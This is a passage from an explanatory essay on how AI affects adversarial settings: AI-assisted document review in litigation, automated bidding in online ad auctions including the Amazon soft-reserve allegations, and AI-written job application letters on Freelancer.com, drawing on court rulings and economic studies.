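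### How a judge can absorb the saving

US federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges must weigh the importance of the issues, the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit. Rule-makers introduced proportionality in 1983 and made it more prominent in 2015, largely out of concern about costs.

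But since expense is part of the test, cheaper review can justify a larger request. Suppose a judge thinks a case warrants $10,000 of discovery. At $1 a document, that pays for 10,000 documents. If AI cuts the price to 10 cents, it pays for 100,000. The judge could allow all 100,000 and leave the total cost unchanged, or keep the limit at 10,000 and reduce the cost to $1,000.

Courts have differed on whether AI review makes large discovery demands reasonable. In 2013, a federal judge in a case involving the oil company Chevron rejected a complaint about burdensome discovery, noting that predictive coding, another name for TAR, made review possible at a "fraction of the cost". In *Schulte*, LinkedIn had used 25 keyword searches to narrow the files before running its AI tool on them, and the plaintiffs wanted it to run the tool on everything. CDS, a company that sells discovery services, reports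 that two of the 19 employees whose files were at issue held about 800 gigabytes between them. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request because processing, storing and checking that much material would be a disproportionate burden even with AI.

That ruling is some evidence against the prediction that judges will give the savings away, but it is narrow. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs never argued that the 25 searches were too restrictive. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, adds that the court weighed the volumes in this case and didn't rule out a different answer as AI gets cheaper.

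A judge can preserve the saving by holding the number of documents steady, as a page limit does, but most of it goes to the side with more documents to search. Engstrom and Engstrom point out that this side is usually a large defendant, and that settlements will shift in its favor. In the $100,000 claim, if AI cuts the company's costs from $30,000 to $6,000 while the employee's stay at $10,000, the settlement falls from $60,000 to $48,000.

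### Reasons the gains might last

That shift looks better if the claim is weak. Suppose an employee has a 5% chance of winning $100,000 and could pursue the case for $2,000, while defending it would cost the company $30,000. If the two sides split the difference, they settle for $19,000, although the claim is worth $5,000 on average. If AI cuts the company's costs to $6,000, the settlement falls to $7,000. Cheaper review therefore removes most of what the employee could gain by threatening the company with legal costs, and most of the reason to make excessive requests.

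The threat of discovery costs matters mainly in big cases against organizations with huge archives, so there is less of it to remove in an ordinary case. Going by the median costs in the federal survey, the two sides' discovery bills differ by about $2,400, which would move a settlement by about $1,200.

Engstrom and Gelbach expect total discovery costs to fall unless the rules change substantially. They doubt that the supply of documents can grow forever, because much of what matters in a lawsuit is communication, and people can only write and read so much. They cite a forecast that the average business user's email would grow from 122 messages a day in 2015 to only 126 in 2019. This argument weakens as software writes more of a company's messages and reports. They concede that their prediction could fail if judges keep approving larger requests.

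AI could also find the decisive document sooner. If both sides see it in the first month, they are more likely to agree about who would win, and can settle before they have spent much. Hiding a document among many others works less well against an opponent whose software can read them all. But the software can search only the documents the other side has handed over, and the other side's lawyers set up the tool that selected them.

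Engstrom and Engstrom warn that one wrong label in a TAR sample could hide a whole category of documents, and that a small team can keep such a choice secret more easily than a large one. Baker McKenzie's *Early Court Approval for AI Document Review* (2026) reports that the judge in *Schulte* wouldn't order LinkedIn to reveal more about its tool's performance because the plaintiffs couldn't identify a concrete problem with the results. Plaintiffs will find it hard to identify a missing document if they have never seen it.

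If judges ordered disclosure in every case, lawyers would fight over the software as well as the documents. *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* (Robey-Phillips and Solinger, 2026) describes opponents and prosecutors already demanding details of how companies use their tools. Judges have to resolve these disputes, so some of the saving on review becomes extra work for the courts.

The side with less money may gain the most from AI review. A lawyer working alone who receives 500,000 documents and reads 100 an hour would need 5,000 hours to read them all, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Without AI, the lawyer would leave most of them unread, so a tool that searches them all gives the lawyer better evidence as well as saving time.

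Engstrom and Engstrom are less hopeful, because defendants' law firms tend to be larger and richer, and companies that are sued often have private records of past settlements. They describe Colossus, software that car insurers have used since the 1990s to value injury claims. A McKinsey review found that Allstate, a large insurer, cut payments on the claims it assessed with Colossus by about 20%. A later regulatory investigation found no systematic underpayment, but Allstate agreed to change how it used the software. Language models have made document reading widely available, but they don't give an injured driver access to an insurer's settlement history.

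### Contracts between law firms

Lawyers also compete when they negotiate contracts. In a merger, the seller's lawyers try to disclose as little as they can without misleading anyone, while the buyer's lawyers look for questions and guarantees that will expose what is missing. Each added clause gives the other side something to answer. Curl and colleagues report that American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016 and became harder to read.

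That growth came before language models, and it isn't necessarily waste. John Coates, the legal scholar who measured it, argues that the new clauses deal with real legal risks. But some scholars think German contracts achieve similar results in fewer words, which suggests that part of the length is a defence against American litigation.

No judge applies a proportionality test to a draft contract, so AI could make agreements much longer. But both sides want the deal to go through, and a good clause can make it worth more to each of them, for example by settling in advance who pays if a factory closes. Curl and colleagues therefore consider contract work less adversarial than litigation. They expect clients to limit how long contracts get, because clients will still need time to understand what they are signing even if AI can draft 50 perfect clauses in an instant.

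## Online advertising: automated bidders against each other

Online advertisers mostly get their tools from the company that sells them the advertising, whereas in trading and litigation each side chose and paid for its own. Google, Amazon and Meta run auctions for ad slots, offer software that bids in those auctions, report how well the ads did and collect the payment. Two rival shoe shops may both leave their bidding to the same company, which earns more when prices rise.

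An advertiser who loses an auction pays nothing, unlike in the contest formula, where everybody pays for their effort. The winner's payment, however high, is a transfer to the platform. Waste arises when a slot goes to an advertiser who has less use for it than a rival, and when bidding takes up computing power and staff time.

### From bids to targets

When someone searches for running shoes, the platform holds an auction before the page loads. It picks ads that might suit the search and predicts how likely the person is to click on each one and then to buy. On search pages, advertisers usually pay only for clicks.

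Advertisers used to set their own bids, perhaps 90 cents a click for one group of keywords and $1.20 for another. An autobidder is software that sets the bids for them. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes how these products developed. With the oldest, advertisers entered a daily budget and a list of keywords, and the software bought as many clicks as it could. With later ones, advertisers set a target, such as an average cost of no more than $40 per sale or a minimum return on each dollar spent.

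The software turns the target into a bid for each auction. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, give the simplest formula:

bid per click = multiplier × predicted chance of a sale × target cost per sale

Suppose a shoe shop sets a target of $40 per sale and the software predicts that 2% of clicks will lead to a sale. With a multiplier of 1 the bid is 80 cents, and with a multiplier of 1.5 it is $1.20. The platform then scores each ad by multiplying its bid by the chance of a click. If 5% of people would click on the shop's ad, the $1.20 bid scores 6 cents. A rival that bids $1.50 for an ad only 2% would click scores 3 cents and loses.

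In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the next ad, here 60 cents a click, so each sale from this search costs the shop $30. In a first-price auction, the shop would pay its own bid of $1.20 a click, or $60 per sale.

Since the $40 target applies to the average cost per sale, a shop that gets some sales for $30 can pay $50 for others. While the average is below $40, the software raises the bid multiplier to win more auctions, and when the average goes above $40, it lowers the multiplier. If the advertiser has set only a budget, the software can make the money last by reducing every bid by the same proportion or by entering only some of the auctions. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) calls the first method pacing and the second throttling.

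Automated bidding spread quickly. In 2019, advertisers who used it accounted for 40–50% of Google's British search advertising revenue, according to the UK competition regulator, cited in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2024). By 2023, over 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding.

### A slot that goes to the wrong advertiser

An autobidder with a return target buys as much value as it can while meeting the target, rather than maximising profit. As a result, a slot can go to an advertiser who values it less than another bidder does.

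The standard example has two bidders and two slots, sold in second-price auctions. A shoe shop would pay up to $1.00 for a slot beside search results for running shoes and up to 10 cents for one beside results for hotels. A hotel has no use for the shoe slot but would pay up to $1.00 for the hotel slot. Both tell their autobidders to get at least a dollar of value for every dollar they spend.

Nobody else wants the shoe slot, so the shop wins it for nothing. Its autobidder can then raise the multiplier to 11. This brings the shop's bid for the hotel slot to $1.10, which beats the hotel's bid of $1.00, and the shop pays $1.00. Across the two slots, the shop has received $1.10 of value for $1.00, so it has met its target. The hotel can't win the slot back, because it would have to pay $1.10 for something worth $1.00.

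If both had bid what each slot was worth to them, each slot would have gone to the advertiser who valued it more, and the hotel would have paid 10 cents.

| | Both bid their true values | Both use autobidders |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's value minus payment | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Hotel's value minus payment | $0.90 | $0.00 |
| Platform's revenue | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| **Total value** | **$2.00** | **$1.10** |

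The two advertisers lose $1.80 between them. Half of that is a transfer to the platform, and the other 90 cents is waste, because a slot that a hotel could have used shows an ad for shoes.

Firms have practical reasons to use a tool that can spend $1.00 on a slot worth 10 cents. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, point out that firms often fix an advertising budget in advance and find it hard to put a money value on a click. They can check whether the software met its target much more easily than whether they could have made a larger profit. The shop's average return looks acceptable, so nothing prompts it to check the hotel slot. A stricter target, such as $1.20 of value per dollar, would have prevented the purchase.

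In an equilibrium, no bidder can do better by changing only its own bids. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. In the example, the best total is 2.00 and the actual total is 1.10, a ratio of about 1.8. If the hotel slot were worth only 1 cent to the shop, the ratio would be nearly 2.

Aggarwal and colleagues report a proof that in second-price auctions, the ratio of the best possible total value to the value advertisers actually receive can't exceed 2, however many bidders and slots there are. If an autobidder's target is to pay no more in total than the value it receives, bidding the full value of every slot never breaks that target, so it has no reason to bid less. If a slot goes to the wrong advertiser, the winner must therefore have paid at least what the slot was worth to the right one. This means the misplaced slots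 can't have been worth more to the right advertisers than all advertisers paid in total, and the targets ensure that advertisers paid no more than the value they received. Advertisers therefore receive at least half of the best possible value.

Changing the auction rules doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022) designed a partly random auction that lowers the bound to 1.8 for two bidders, but they also proved that no auction can improve on 2 as the number of advertisers grows.

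*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) compares the guarantees with and without autobidders. The table shows the share of the best possible total value that the auction achieves in the worst case.

| Who is bidding | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Only bidders who maximise profit | 100% | 86% |
| A mixture | 50% | 46% |
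| Only autobidders | 50% | 50% |

Real markets probably do better than this. The example works only because no one else competes with the shop for a valuable slot. If a second shoe shop had wanted the first slot just as much, its price would have risen to $1.00, and the shop would have had nothing left to spend on the hotel slot.

### Better software, lower total value

Google's exchange for display ads, such as banners on other companies' websites, moved to first-price auctions in September 2019, and much of the industry made the same change around that time. Winners in these auctions pay what they bid, so an autobidder that applies a single multiplier to all its bids can't take the hotel's slot. With a multiplier of 11, the shop would have to pay $11 for the shoe slot too. The shop and every other advertiser can meet their targets only by keeping their multipliers at 1, so they all bid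 their true values and each slot goes to the advertiser that values it most.

More capable software brings the problem back. Suppose the shop's autobidder can use different multipliers for shoe and hotel searches. It bids 1 cent for the shoe slot and $1.01 for the hotel slot, wins both, and pays $1.02 for $1.10 of value.

Deng, Mao and colleagues' *Autobidder's Dilemma* (2024) shows that the guarantee falls as autobidders gain finer control. When each autobidder uses one multiplier for the whole market, first-price auctions keep 100% of the value. The guarantee drops to at most 80% when autobidders can divide the market into two or more parts, and to 50% when they can choose a separate multiplier for every auction. The loss is smaller if all the main rivals have slots worth competing for in each part of the market, because autobidders then find it harder to win slots cheaply and spend the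 savings elsewhere.

If rivals' bids stay the same, finer control never makes an advertiser worse off, so each has a reason to want it. Deng and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that led the hospital and the insurer to buy tools that left both worse off. The comparison isn't exact, because of the two advertisers in the example, only the hotel loses, while the shoe shop comes out ahead. The platform's revenue also falls, from $2.00 to $1.02, so it has its own reason to be careful about how much freedom it gives the software.

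In a 2023 simulation, Deng and colleagues examined typical results instead of the worst case. Finer control again lowered total value in first-price auctions, although these still did better than the second-price formats. The researchers, all at Google, generated their data from random distributions and deliberately used no data from real auctions. Their results support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but can't show how much value actual advertisers lose.

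### Bids that may never settle

All these guarantees assume that every autobidder has found its best multiplier. But each autobidder's costs depend on the others' bids. When a shop's autobidder bids more, its rival's clicks get more expensive and the rival's autobidder cuts back. The shop's clicks then get cheaper, so its autobidder bids more again.

Anagnostides and colleagues study a simple rule that raises the multiplier when there is room under the target and lowers it when there isn't. They prove that in second-price auctions, even two autobidders competing for two slots can behave chaotically if they adjust in large enough steps. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so nobody can predict bids far ahead. Larger groups of autobidders can be chaotic even when they adjust smoothly, because they can closely reproduce the behaviour of Chua's circuit, an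 electronic circuit known for chaos.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe proofs that some bidding algorithms achieve at least half of the best possible total value even if their bids never settle. But when bids are unstable, an advertiser whose clicks suddenly cost more can't easily tell whether a rival has raised its target, the platform has changed its pricing, or several autobidders are reacting to one another.

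Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that, in second-price auctions, even a platform that sees all the bids can find it extremely difficult to steer autobidders towards a good equilibrium. Just deciding whether any equilibrium keeps noticeably more than half of the best value is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Huang and colleagues show that calculating an exact equilibrium is also very hard in general, even if at most two bidders want each slot and each bidder wants at most four slots.

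These proofs use markets that the researchers built to be difficult. Real autobidders may reach a good outcome without anyone calculating it, but no platform can count on a quick, general method for finding one.

### Who pays when bidding changes

Automated bidders can take a long time to adapt to new rules. In early 2019, an anonymous advertising platform switched from second-price to first-price auctions. Winning bidders now had to pay their own bids, so bidders should have started to bid less than a slot was worth to them. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) compares bids before and after the switch for the same ad in the same position on the same web page. The bidders were specialist firms that buy slots automatically for advertisers.

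Their bids fell by about 5% on average, which was much too little. The bids on the average ad would have made sense only if a slot had suddenly become at least 30% more valuable to the advertiser. Three months later, bids on about three-quarters of the ads were still too high.

Yet the website's revenue and ad prices, which rose after the switch, returned to their old levels after about five weeks. Other bidders must have adjusted, or the same ones adjusted only on newer ads. The extra money advertisers paid in those weeks was a transfer to the publisher. The study covers a small number of long-running ads on one publisher's site, so it can't show how the whole market behaved. It does show that expensive, heavily used bidding software can stay far from its best strategy for months, which is another reason not to read the equilibrium results as forecasts.

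Automated bidding may also affect what shoppers pay for products. Bergemann and colleagues model firms that sell both through a platform and on their own websites. Shoppers on the platform can look up a firm's website price, so the firm can't charge them more in an ad than on its website. If it raises its website price, it loses some loyal customers but can charge the platform's shoppers more.

In an auction, rivals limit how much a firm can charge on its own website. A high website price makes it more profitable for a rival to win over the firm's shoppers, so the rival bids more for the ad slot. In what Bergemann and colleagues call a managed campaign, the firm pays a fixed sum and the platform decides which ads to show and at what product price. The platform can then protect the firm from being undercut, which removes the limit on its website price.

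Suppose there are two firms, half of all customers shop through the platform, and the amounts customers would pay are spread evenly between zero and $100. Without the platform, each firm would charge $50 on its website. In the model, the price is about $59 with auctions and $73 with a managed campaign. Much of the increase is a transfer from customers who still buy. The waste comes from loyal customers who would have bought at $59 but won't pay $73.

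Bergemann and colleagues assume a platform that has no competitors, knows what every shopper would pay, and sets personal prices that respond to the prices on firms' websites. An ordinary autobidder has none of these advantages, so the $73 is better read as a warning about what managed campaigns could become.

Saremi and Subramanian (2026), in *Automated Targeted Bidding for Sponsored Ads on E-Commerce Platforms*, find a similar effect with less powerful software, which only adjusts a seller's bid according to how likely each shopper is to buy. In their model, sellers raise their product prices to limit competition for ads. A smaller share of the people who see or click on an ad may then buy, even though the software targets ads more precisely. The platform often earns less from advertising but more from its commission on sales. Someone who looked only at advertising costs would conclude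 that competition had eased and miss the higher prices that shoppers pay.

### Click prices and what they buy

It is hard to tell whether advertisers now get more for their money, because the companies that sell the ads produce most of the figures. Amazon reports that the average price of a click on its main type of ad, Sponsored Products, rose only in line with inflation between 2019 and 2024. It also reports that the share of clicks leading to a purchase rose by more than 24% for individual advertisers between 2021 and 2025.

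If both held over the same period, the advertising cost of each sale would have fallen by about a fifth after inflation. But the periods differ, and Amazon chose them. A higher purchase rate could also mean that the software has got better at finding people who were about to buy anyway, in which case the platform would credit the ads with sales they didn't cause.

Advertisers can check such figures with their own statistical models, but these can also be wrong. The trade publication PPC Land describes a 2026 simulation by Niklas Heusch of the online retailer Zalando. Heusch set the true return on search advertising at 4.20 times spending, but a standard model estimated it at 10.61. Firms advertise more when they expect to sell more, so the model attributed existing demand to the ads. A method based on regional experiments, which compare places with different levels of advertising, came much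 closer, at 4.14. The data were artificial, so the error in real campaigns may be larger or smaller, but its cause is common.

### When the auctioneer also does the bidding

In 2020, the UK competition regulator warned that a platform with market power could use automated bidding or minimum prices to take more from advertisers. By 2026, Amazon and Google both faced accusations of this kind.

Amazon released its click-price figures in response to a lawsuit. On 31 August 2026, the FTC (the US consumer protection regulator) and 22 states accused it of misleading advertisers about its auctions. Amazon earns more than $68 billion a year from advertising, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales*.

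For years, Amazon told advertisers that the winner of an auction would pay about a cent more than the next-highest bid. The complaint alleges that Amazon chose the winner and then applied a hidden minimum price, which staff called a soft reserve. An advertiser who bid $2 when the next bid was $1 would expect to pay $1.01, but would pay $1.80 if the soft reserve was $1.80, and the full $2 if it was $2 or more. PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, advertisers paid their full bid on 4% of clicks in autumn 2020, 70% by 2022 and 79% in 2024. The Nebraska Attorney General says Amazon executives called the practice an "incredibly effective way to drive revenue".

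The Next Web's *The FTC says Amazon charged advertisers the wrong price* explains that bidders can safely bid what a click is worth to them if they pay only slightly more than the next bid, but should bid less if they pay their own bid. Advertisers who believed Amazon's description would therefore have bid too much, as bidders did after the 2019 switch, but without knowing that the rules were different.

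The alleged charge came after Amazon had picked the winner, so it wouldn't directly have changed who got the slot. Its direct effect would have been to move money from sellers to Amazon. It could still have caused waste if sellers raised their product prices or stopped advertising things that shoppers wanted.

The complaint also explains why sellers struggled to notice. Amazon didn't itemise its bills by click, and an automatic adjustment could raise a bid by up to 900%, so sellers often didn't know what they had bid. In December 2021, Amazon removed a limit on the extra charge, and within three days more than 20 agencies and advertisers complained about rising prices. Staff then drafted a reply that blamed holiday shopping.

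Amazon has publicly denied overcharging anyone. It says nobody pays more than they bid, and accuses the FTC of relying on a few simplified communications. It also estimates that in 2026, advertisers will sell at least 58% more than they would if it ranked ads by bid alone. Even if that is right, the estimate is about how Amazon chooses the winning ad, so it doesn't address the dispute over what the winner pays.

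In 2026, Google changed how its autobidders treat a target when the campaign also has a limited budget. It announced the change and its likely effect in advance. Poulain's *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem* gives the example of an advertiser who set a target of $10 per sale but had been getting sales for $5. The software now bids more aggressively, and the cost per sale moves towards $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target.

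Poulain objects that advertisers had treated the target as a ceiling, and that a company that earns money from advertisers' spending can't also be their impartial agent. Poulain's employer, an advertising agency, sells the human supervision that the column recommends, but the conflict of interest Poulain describes is real. In the economists' models, an autobidder gets as many sales as the budget allows, so it would keep buying them at $5.

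If the advertiser spends its full budget of $1,000 a day both before and after the change, it gets 200 sales at a cost of $5 per sale and 100 at $10. Google collects $1,000 either way, and if the advertiser now wins fewer slots, Google can sell the others to somebody else.

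## Job applications: what happened when tailored letters became free

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its members a tool that wrote a tailored application letter with one click, using the job description and the freelancer's profile. The platform connects people who need a small task done, such as fixing a website, with freelancers around the world. An employer posts a job description, and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. The platform ranks the replies by each freelancer's record and reviews. The employer usually chats privately with a few freelancers, then hires one of them or nobody.

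Until then, tailoring a letter had taken effort, which made it the kind of signal Spence described. The launch was a good test of what happens when such a signal takes almost no effort to produce. Freelancer.com didn't announce the tool in advance, offered it only on its more expensive membership plans and recorded every click. Employers couldn't see who had the tool or which letters came from it.

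### The one-click letter writer

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) used the platform's records from January to September 2023. The records cover 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, or about 51 per job.

The researchers measured tailoring by comparing the words in a letter with the words in the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. A letter that shares no relevant words with the post scores 0, and one that uses the same words in the same proportions scores 1. Before the launch, letters from freelancers who would later get the tool scored 0.11 on average. One AI-written letter, for a job adding a scrolling section to a website, scored 0.54.

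Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers with access tried the tool, and freelancers used it to write about one in six of all letters after the launch. To estimate its effect, Cui and colleagues compared how letters changed among 3,853 freelancers who had access and 14,395 who didn't. Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average), a figure that includes letters people with access wrote without the tool. Using the tool increased tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, to about 2.6 times the earlier average. Freelancers who had tailored their letters least before the launch gained the most.

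OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the button appeared, and Cui and colleagues had to assume that its effect had already settled. Freelancers without the button could also use ChatGPT, so the comparison measures what the button added rather than the full effect of AI writing.

Access may also have helped freelancers get a private chat with the employer, which the researchers call a callback. The estimated chance of a callback rose from about 7.4% to 7.8%, but this result doesn't hold up if the two groups were already following slightly different trends.

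### Employers stopped relying on letters

Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, that advantage fell by 52%, to about 0.24 points, and tailoring was no longer linked to job offers.

These figures compare all applications before and after the launch, so other changes in the spring of 2023, such as the spread of GPT-4, may have contributed. But the drop came within a month of the launch and lasted. It was also larger among employers who had hired on the platform before (51%) than among new ones (29%), perhaps because returning employers knew what applications used to look like.

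Tailoring a letter also became less useful to applicants who wrote their own. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers couldn't be sure which letters were which, so they gave everyone less credit for tailoring.

Employers gave more weight to freelancers' reputations instead. The link between reputation scores and callbacks grew by 22%, although the link between scores and final offers barely changed. A reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one yet.

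Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to a chat, a hire or a finished project. The prices freelancers asked for and those employers agreed to pay also stayed level. One reason may be that letters had never mattered much. Even before the launch, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback.

### What a good letter used to be worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. They looked at 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They scored each letter out of 18 by having a language model from Meta answer nine questions about it, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter copied from one of the freelancer's earlier applications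 got no points on those questions.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances as much as bidding $26 less (the average bid was $149). By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15.

Employers could still tell which letters were better in 2024, because scores varied more than before ChatGPT, but they had less reason to prefer the better ones. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, and among those hired, the ones with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, better letters no longer predicted five-star ratings. Letters from the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT, and among the tool's letters, those that took longer to submit scored lower.

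The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted good work in 2024. In Cui and colleagues' records, freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute, but they won more jobs when they spent longer on the draft. Neither result proves that extra time causes success, since people may take more care over jobs that suit them. But it seems that careful freelancers were still better hires, and that employers could no longer recognise them by their letters.

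### A simulated market without signals

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up with worse freelancers, because the records don't measure ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated it with a model, using only data from before ChatGPT.

In the model, each freelancer knows her own ability and the lowest pay she would accept for the job. She chooses a price and how much effort to put into her letter. As in Spence's theory, able freelancers find the effort easier, so they usually write better letters. Chance also affects how a letter turns out, so the employer can only estimate ability from it. The employer considers that estimate, the price and the freelancer's record, then hires the most attractive candidate or nobody.

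The researchers inferred freelancers' ability from how long they spent writing their letters. Suppose a job would leave a freelancer $60 better off, and another minute on the letter would raise her chance of getting it by half a percentage point. That minute is worth 30 cents to her. If she stops writing at this point, she must find the effort of another minute about as bad as losing 30 cents. Someone who faces the same odds but writes for five minutes before stopping must find the work easier than someone who stops after one, so the model assigns her a higher ability. The researchers inferred the lowest pay freelancers would accept from the prices they chose in much the same way.

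Galdin and Silbert estimate from employers' choices that they would pay $52 more for a freelancer whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The letter was employers' best guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. A freelancer's reputation, country and speed in finding the job together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Finally, the researchers simulated a market in which AI has made letters effortless to write and therefore useless as signals of ability. Freelancers compete only on price, and employers have to guess their ability from the other information they can see.

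| Outcome | Change without signals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Total gain for both sides | −1% |

The total gain to employers and freelancers falls much less than the changes in hiring suggest, because able freelancers tend to have higher costs. Suppose an employer would value a strong freelancer's work at $200, and the freelancer would give up $90 of other earnings to do it, for a gain of $110. A weak freelancer's work would be worth $170 and mean giving up $65, for a gain of $105. If the strong freelancer charges $110 and the weak one $85, an employer who hires the weak one gets work worth $30 less but pays $25 less.

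This loss comes from employers having less information, not from duplicated effort, as when two litigants both write more and cancel each other out. In the simulation, freelancers put no effort into their letters, and the time they save partly offsets the harm from worse hiring choices.

Applying already took little time, though. Before ChatGPT, the average freelancer spent a minute and a half reading the job post and replying. With 29 applications per job, applicants spent about 43 minutes in total. By 2024, each application took just over a minute, but there were about 63 per job, so the total rose to about 68 minutes. These figures are rough because the records include times for only some applications, and AI may not explain the whole increase in applications. The simulation doesn't include this rise in total time because it keeps the number of applicants the same.

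In the model, ability also means only whatever makes a good letter easier to write, so a brilliant programmer who struggles with English would look less able than she is. The model also implies that more than a quarter of freelancers would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert think this is because a first job helps a freelancer build a reputation, a benefit the model leaves out. The 19% and 14% are therefore better read as a sign of who gains and loses than as exact forecasts.

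### Why the two studies are compatible

Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring or wages, while Galdin and Silbert predict that able freelancers lose a fifth of their jobs. Both can be right, because the first study counted how many jobs employers filled and the second estimated who filled them. If a weaker freelancer replaces a stronger one, the number of filled jobs stays the same.

The predicted changes in the totals are also small. In the simulation, the share of jobs filled drops only from 40.9% to 40.2%. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas in 2023 tailored letters were still about half as strongly linked to callbacks as before. If the effect on wages was also about half as large as in the simulation, wages would have fallen by 2.5%, which would be easy to miss in a few months of weekly averages.

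Over the longer period, Galdin and Silbert's records show changes of about the predicted size. The average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, and the share of jobs filled was 3% lower. But more competition among applicants could also have lowered prices.

The studies seem to disagree most about reputation. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers made up for less informative letters by relying more on work histories, which would explain why they kept filling jobs at the same rate. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation is a very weak indicator of the ability that letters used to reveal. Employers may have switched to a signal that was harder to fake but less informative than letters had been. If so, more projects should have failed, but Cui and colleagues saw no sign of that in the first few months. Detailed ratings of finished work would be a better test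 than completion rates, since an employer may accept a mediocre website and mark the job as done.

### Recruiters at four large firms

Most people don't look for work on freelance platforms, and an employer filling a permanent job may read letters more carefully. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, tested this with 137 students at two Dutch universities in the spring of 2024. The students had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers chose at random who could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the firm then graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

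ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant in such a small sample. Weaker letters improved most. Yet the students who used it were not clearly more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clear writing and the student's reasons for wanting the job. It cut the rate of language errors by 39% but introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Most students asked it for help with the section on motivation, but that section didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

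In a second experiment, 401 recruiters, mostly in the UK, graded some of the same letters online. They guessed which ones involved ChatGPT correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told them which ones did, the recruiters gave higher grades to the best letters that students had written alone and were more willing to interview those students, but they didn't mark down the AI-assisted letters. This suggests that disclosure could restore some of the value of an unassisted letter as a signal. However, the researchers used only 12 letters, with just four in the top group, so something else about those four might explain the result.

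Abbas Nejad and colleagues also built a model in which the best graduates normally end up at the most productive firms. AI makes graduates harder to rank, so more of them end up at the wrong firms. They estimate that this mismatch lowers total output by at most 0.8%, close to the 1% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, although the two models work differently.

### When AI helps the better applicant

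AI writing can make applicants easier or harder to tell apart, depending on whose pitches it improves more. Suppose that without AI, an expert's pitch would score 6 and a novice's would score 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's score and 2 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1. If it adds 2 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 3.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) built a model around this difference and tested it in online experiments in 2023. They asked 343 people to pitch themselves for jobs in data science or consulting, or to pitch start-ups in education or retail. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be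 an expert.

Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT made screening 4–9% less accurate. The 4% figure is the increase in evaluators' uncertainty. The 9% figure comes from measuring error on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small errors. On the ordinary scale, the average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance.

Half of the pitches came from experts, so an evaluator who ignored the text and always answered "50%" would have had an error of 0.25. The real evaluators did worse than that even on pitches written without ChatGPT. They learned so little from the pitches that AI could hardly make their judgments much worse. They still seemed to notice a difference, because they offered about $2 more for an independent check when a pitch was AI-assisted, on top of an average of $37.

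Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators made smaller errors on the logarithmic scale. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know the English terms in their field can give ChatGPT better instructions and catch its mistakes. Many Freelancer.com users also live outside the main English-speaking countries, but its tool needed only one click, which left little room for expertise, and the weakest letters improved most.

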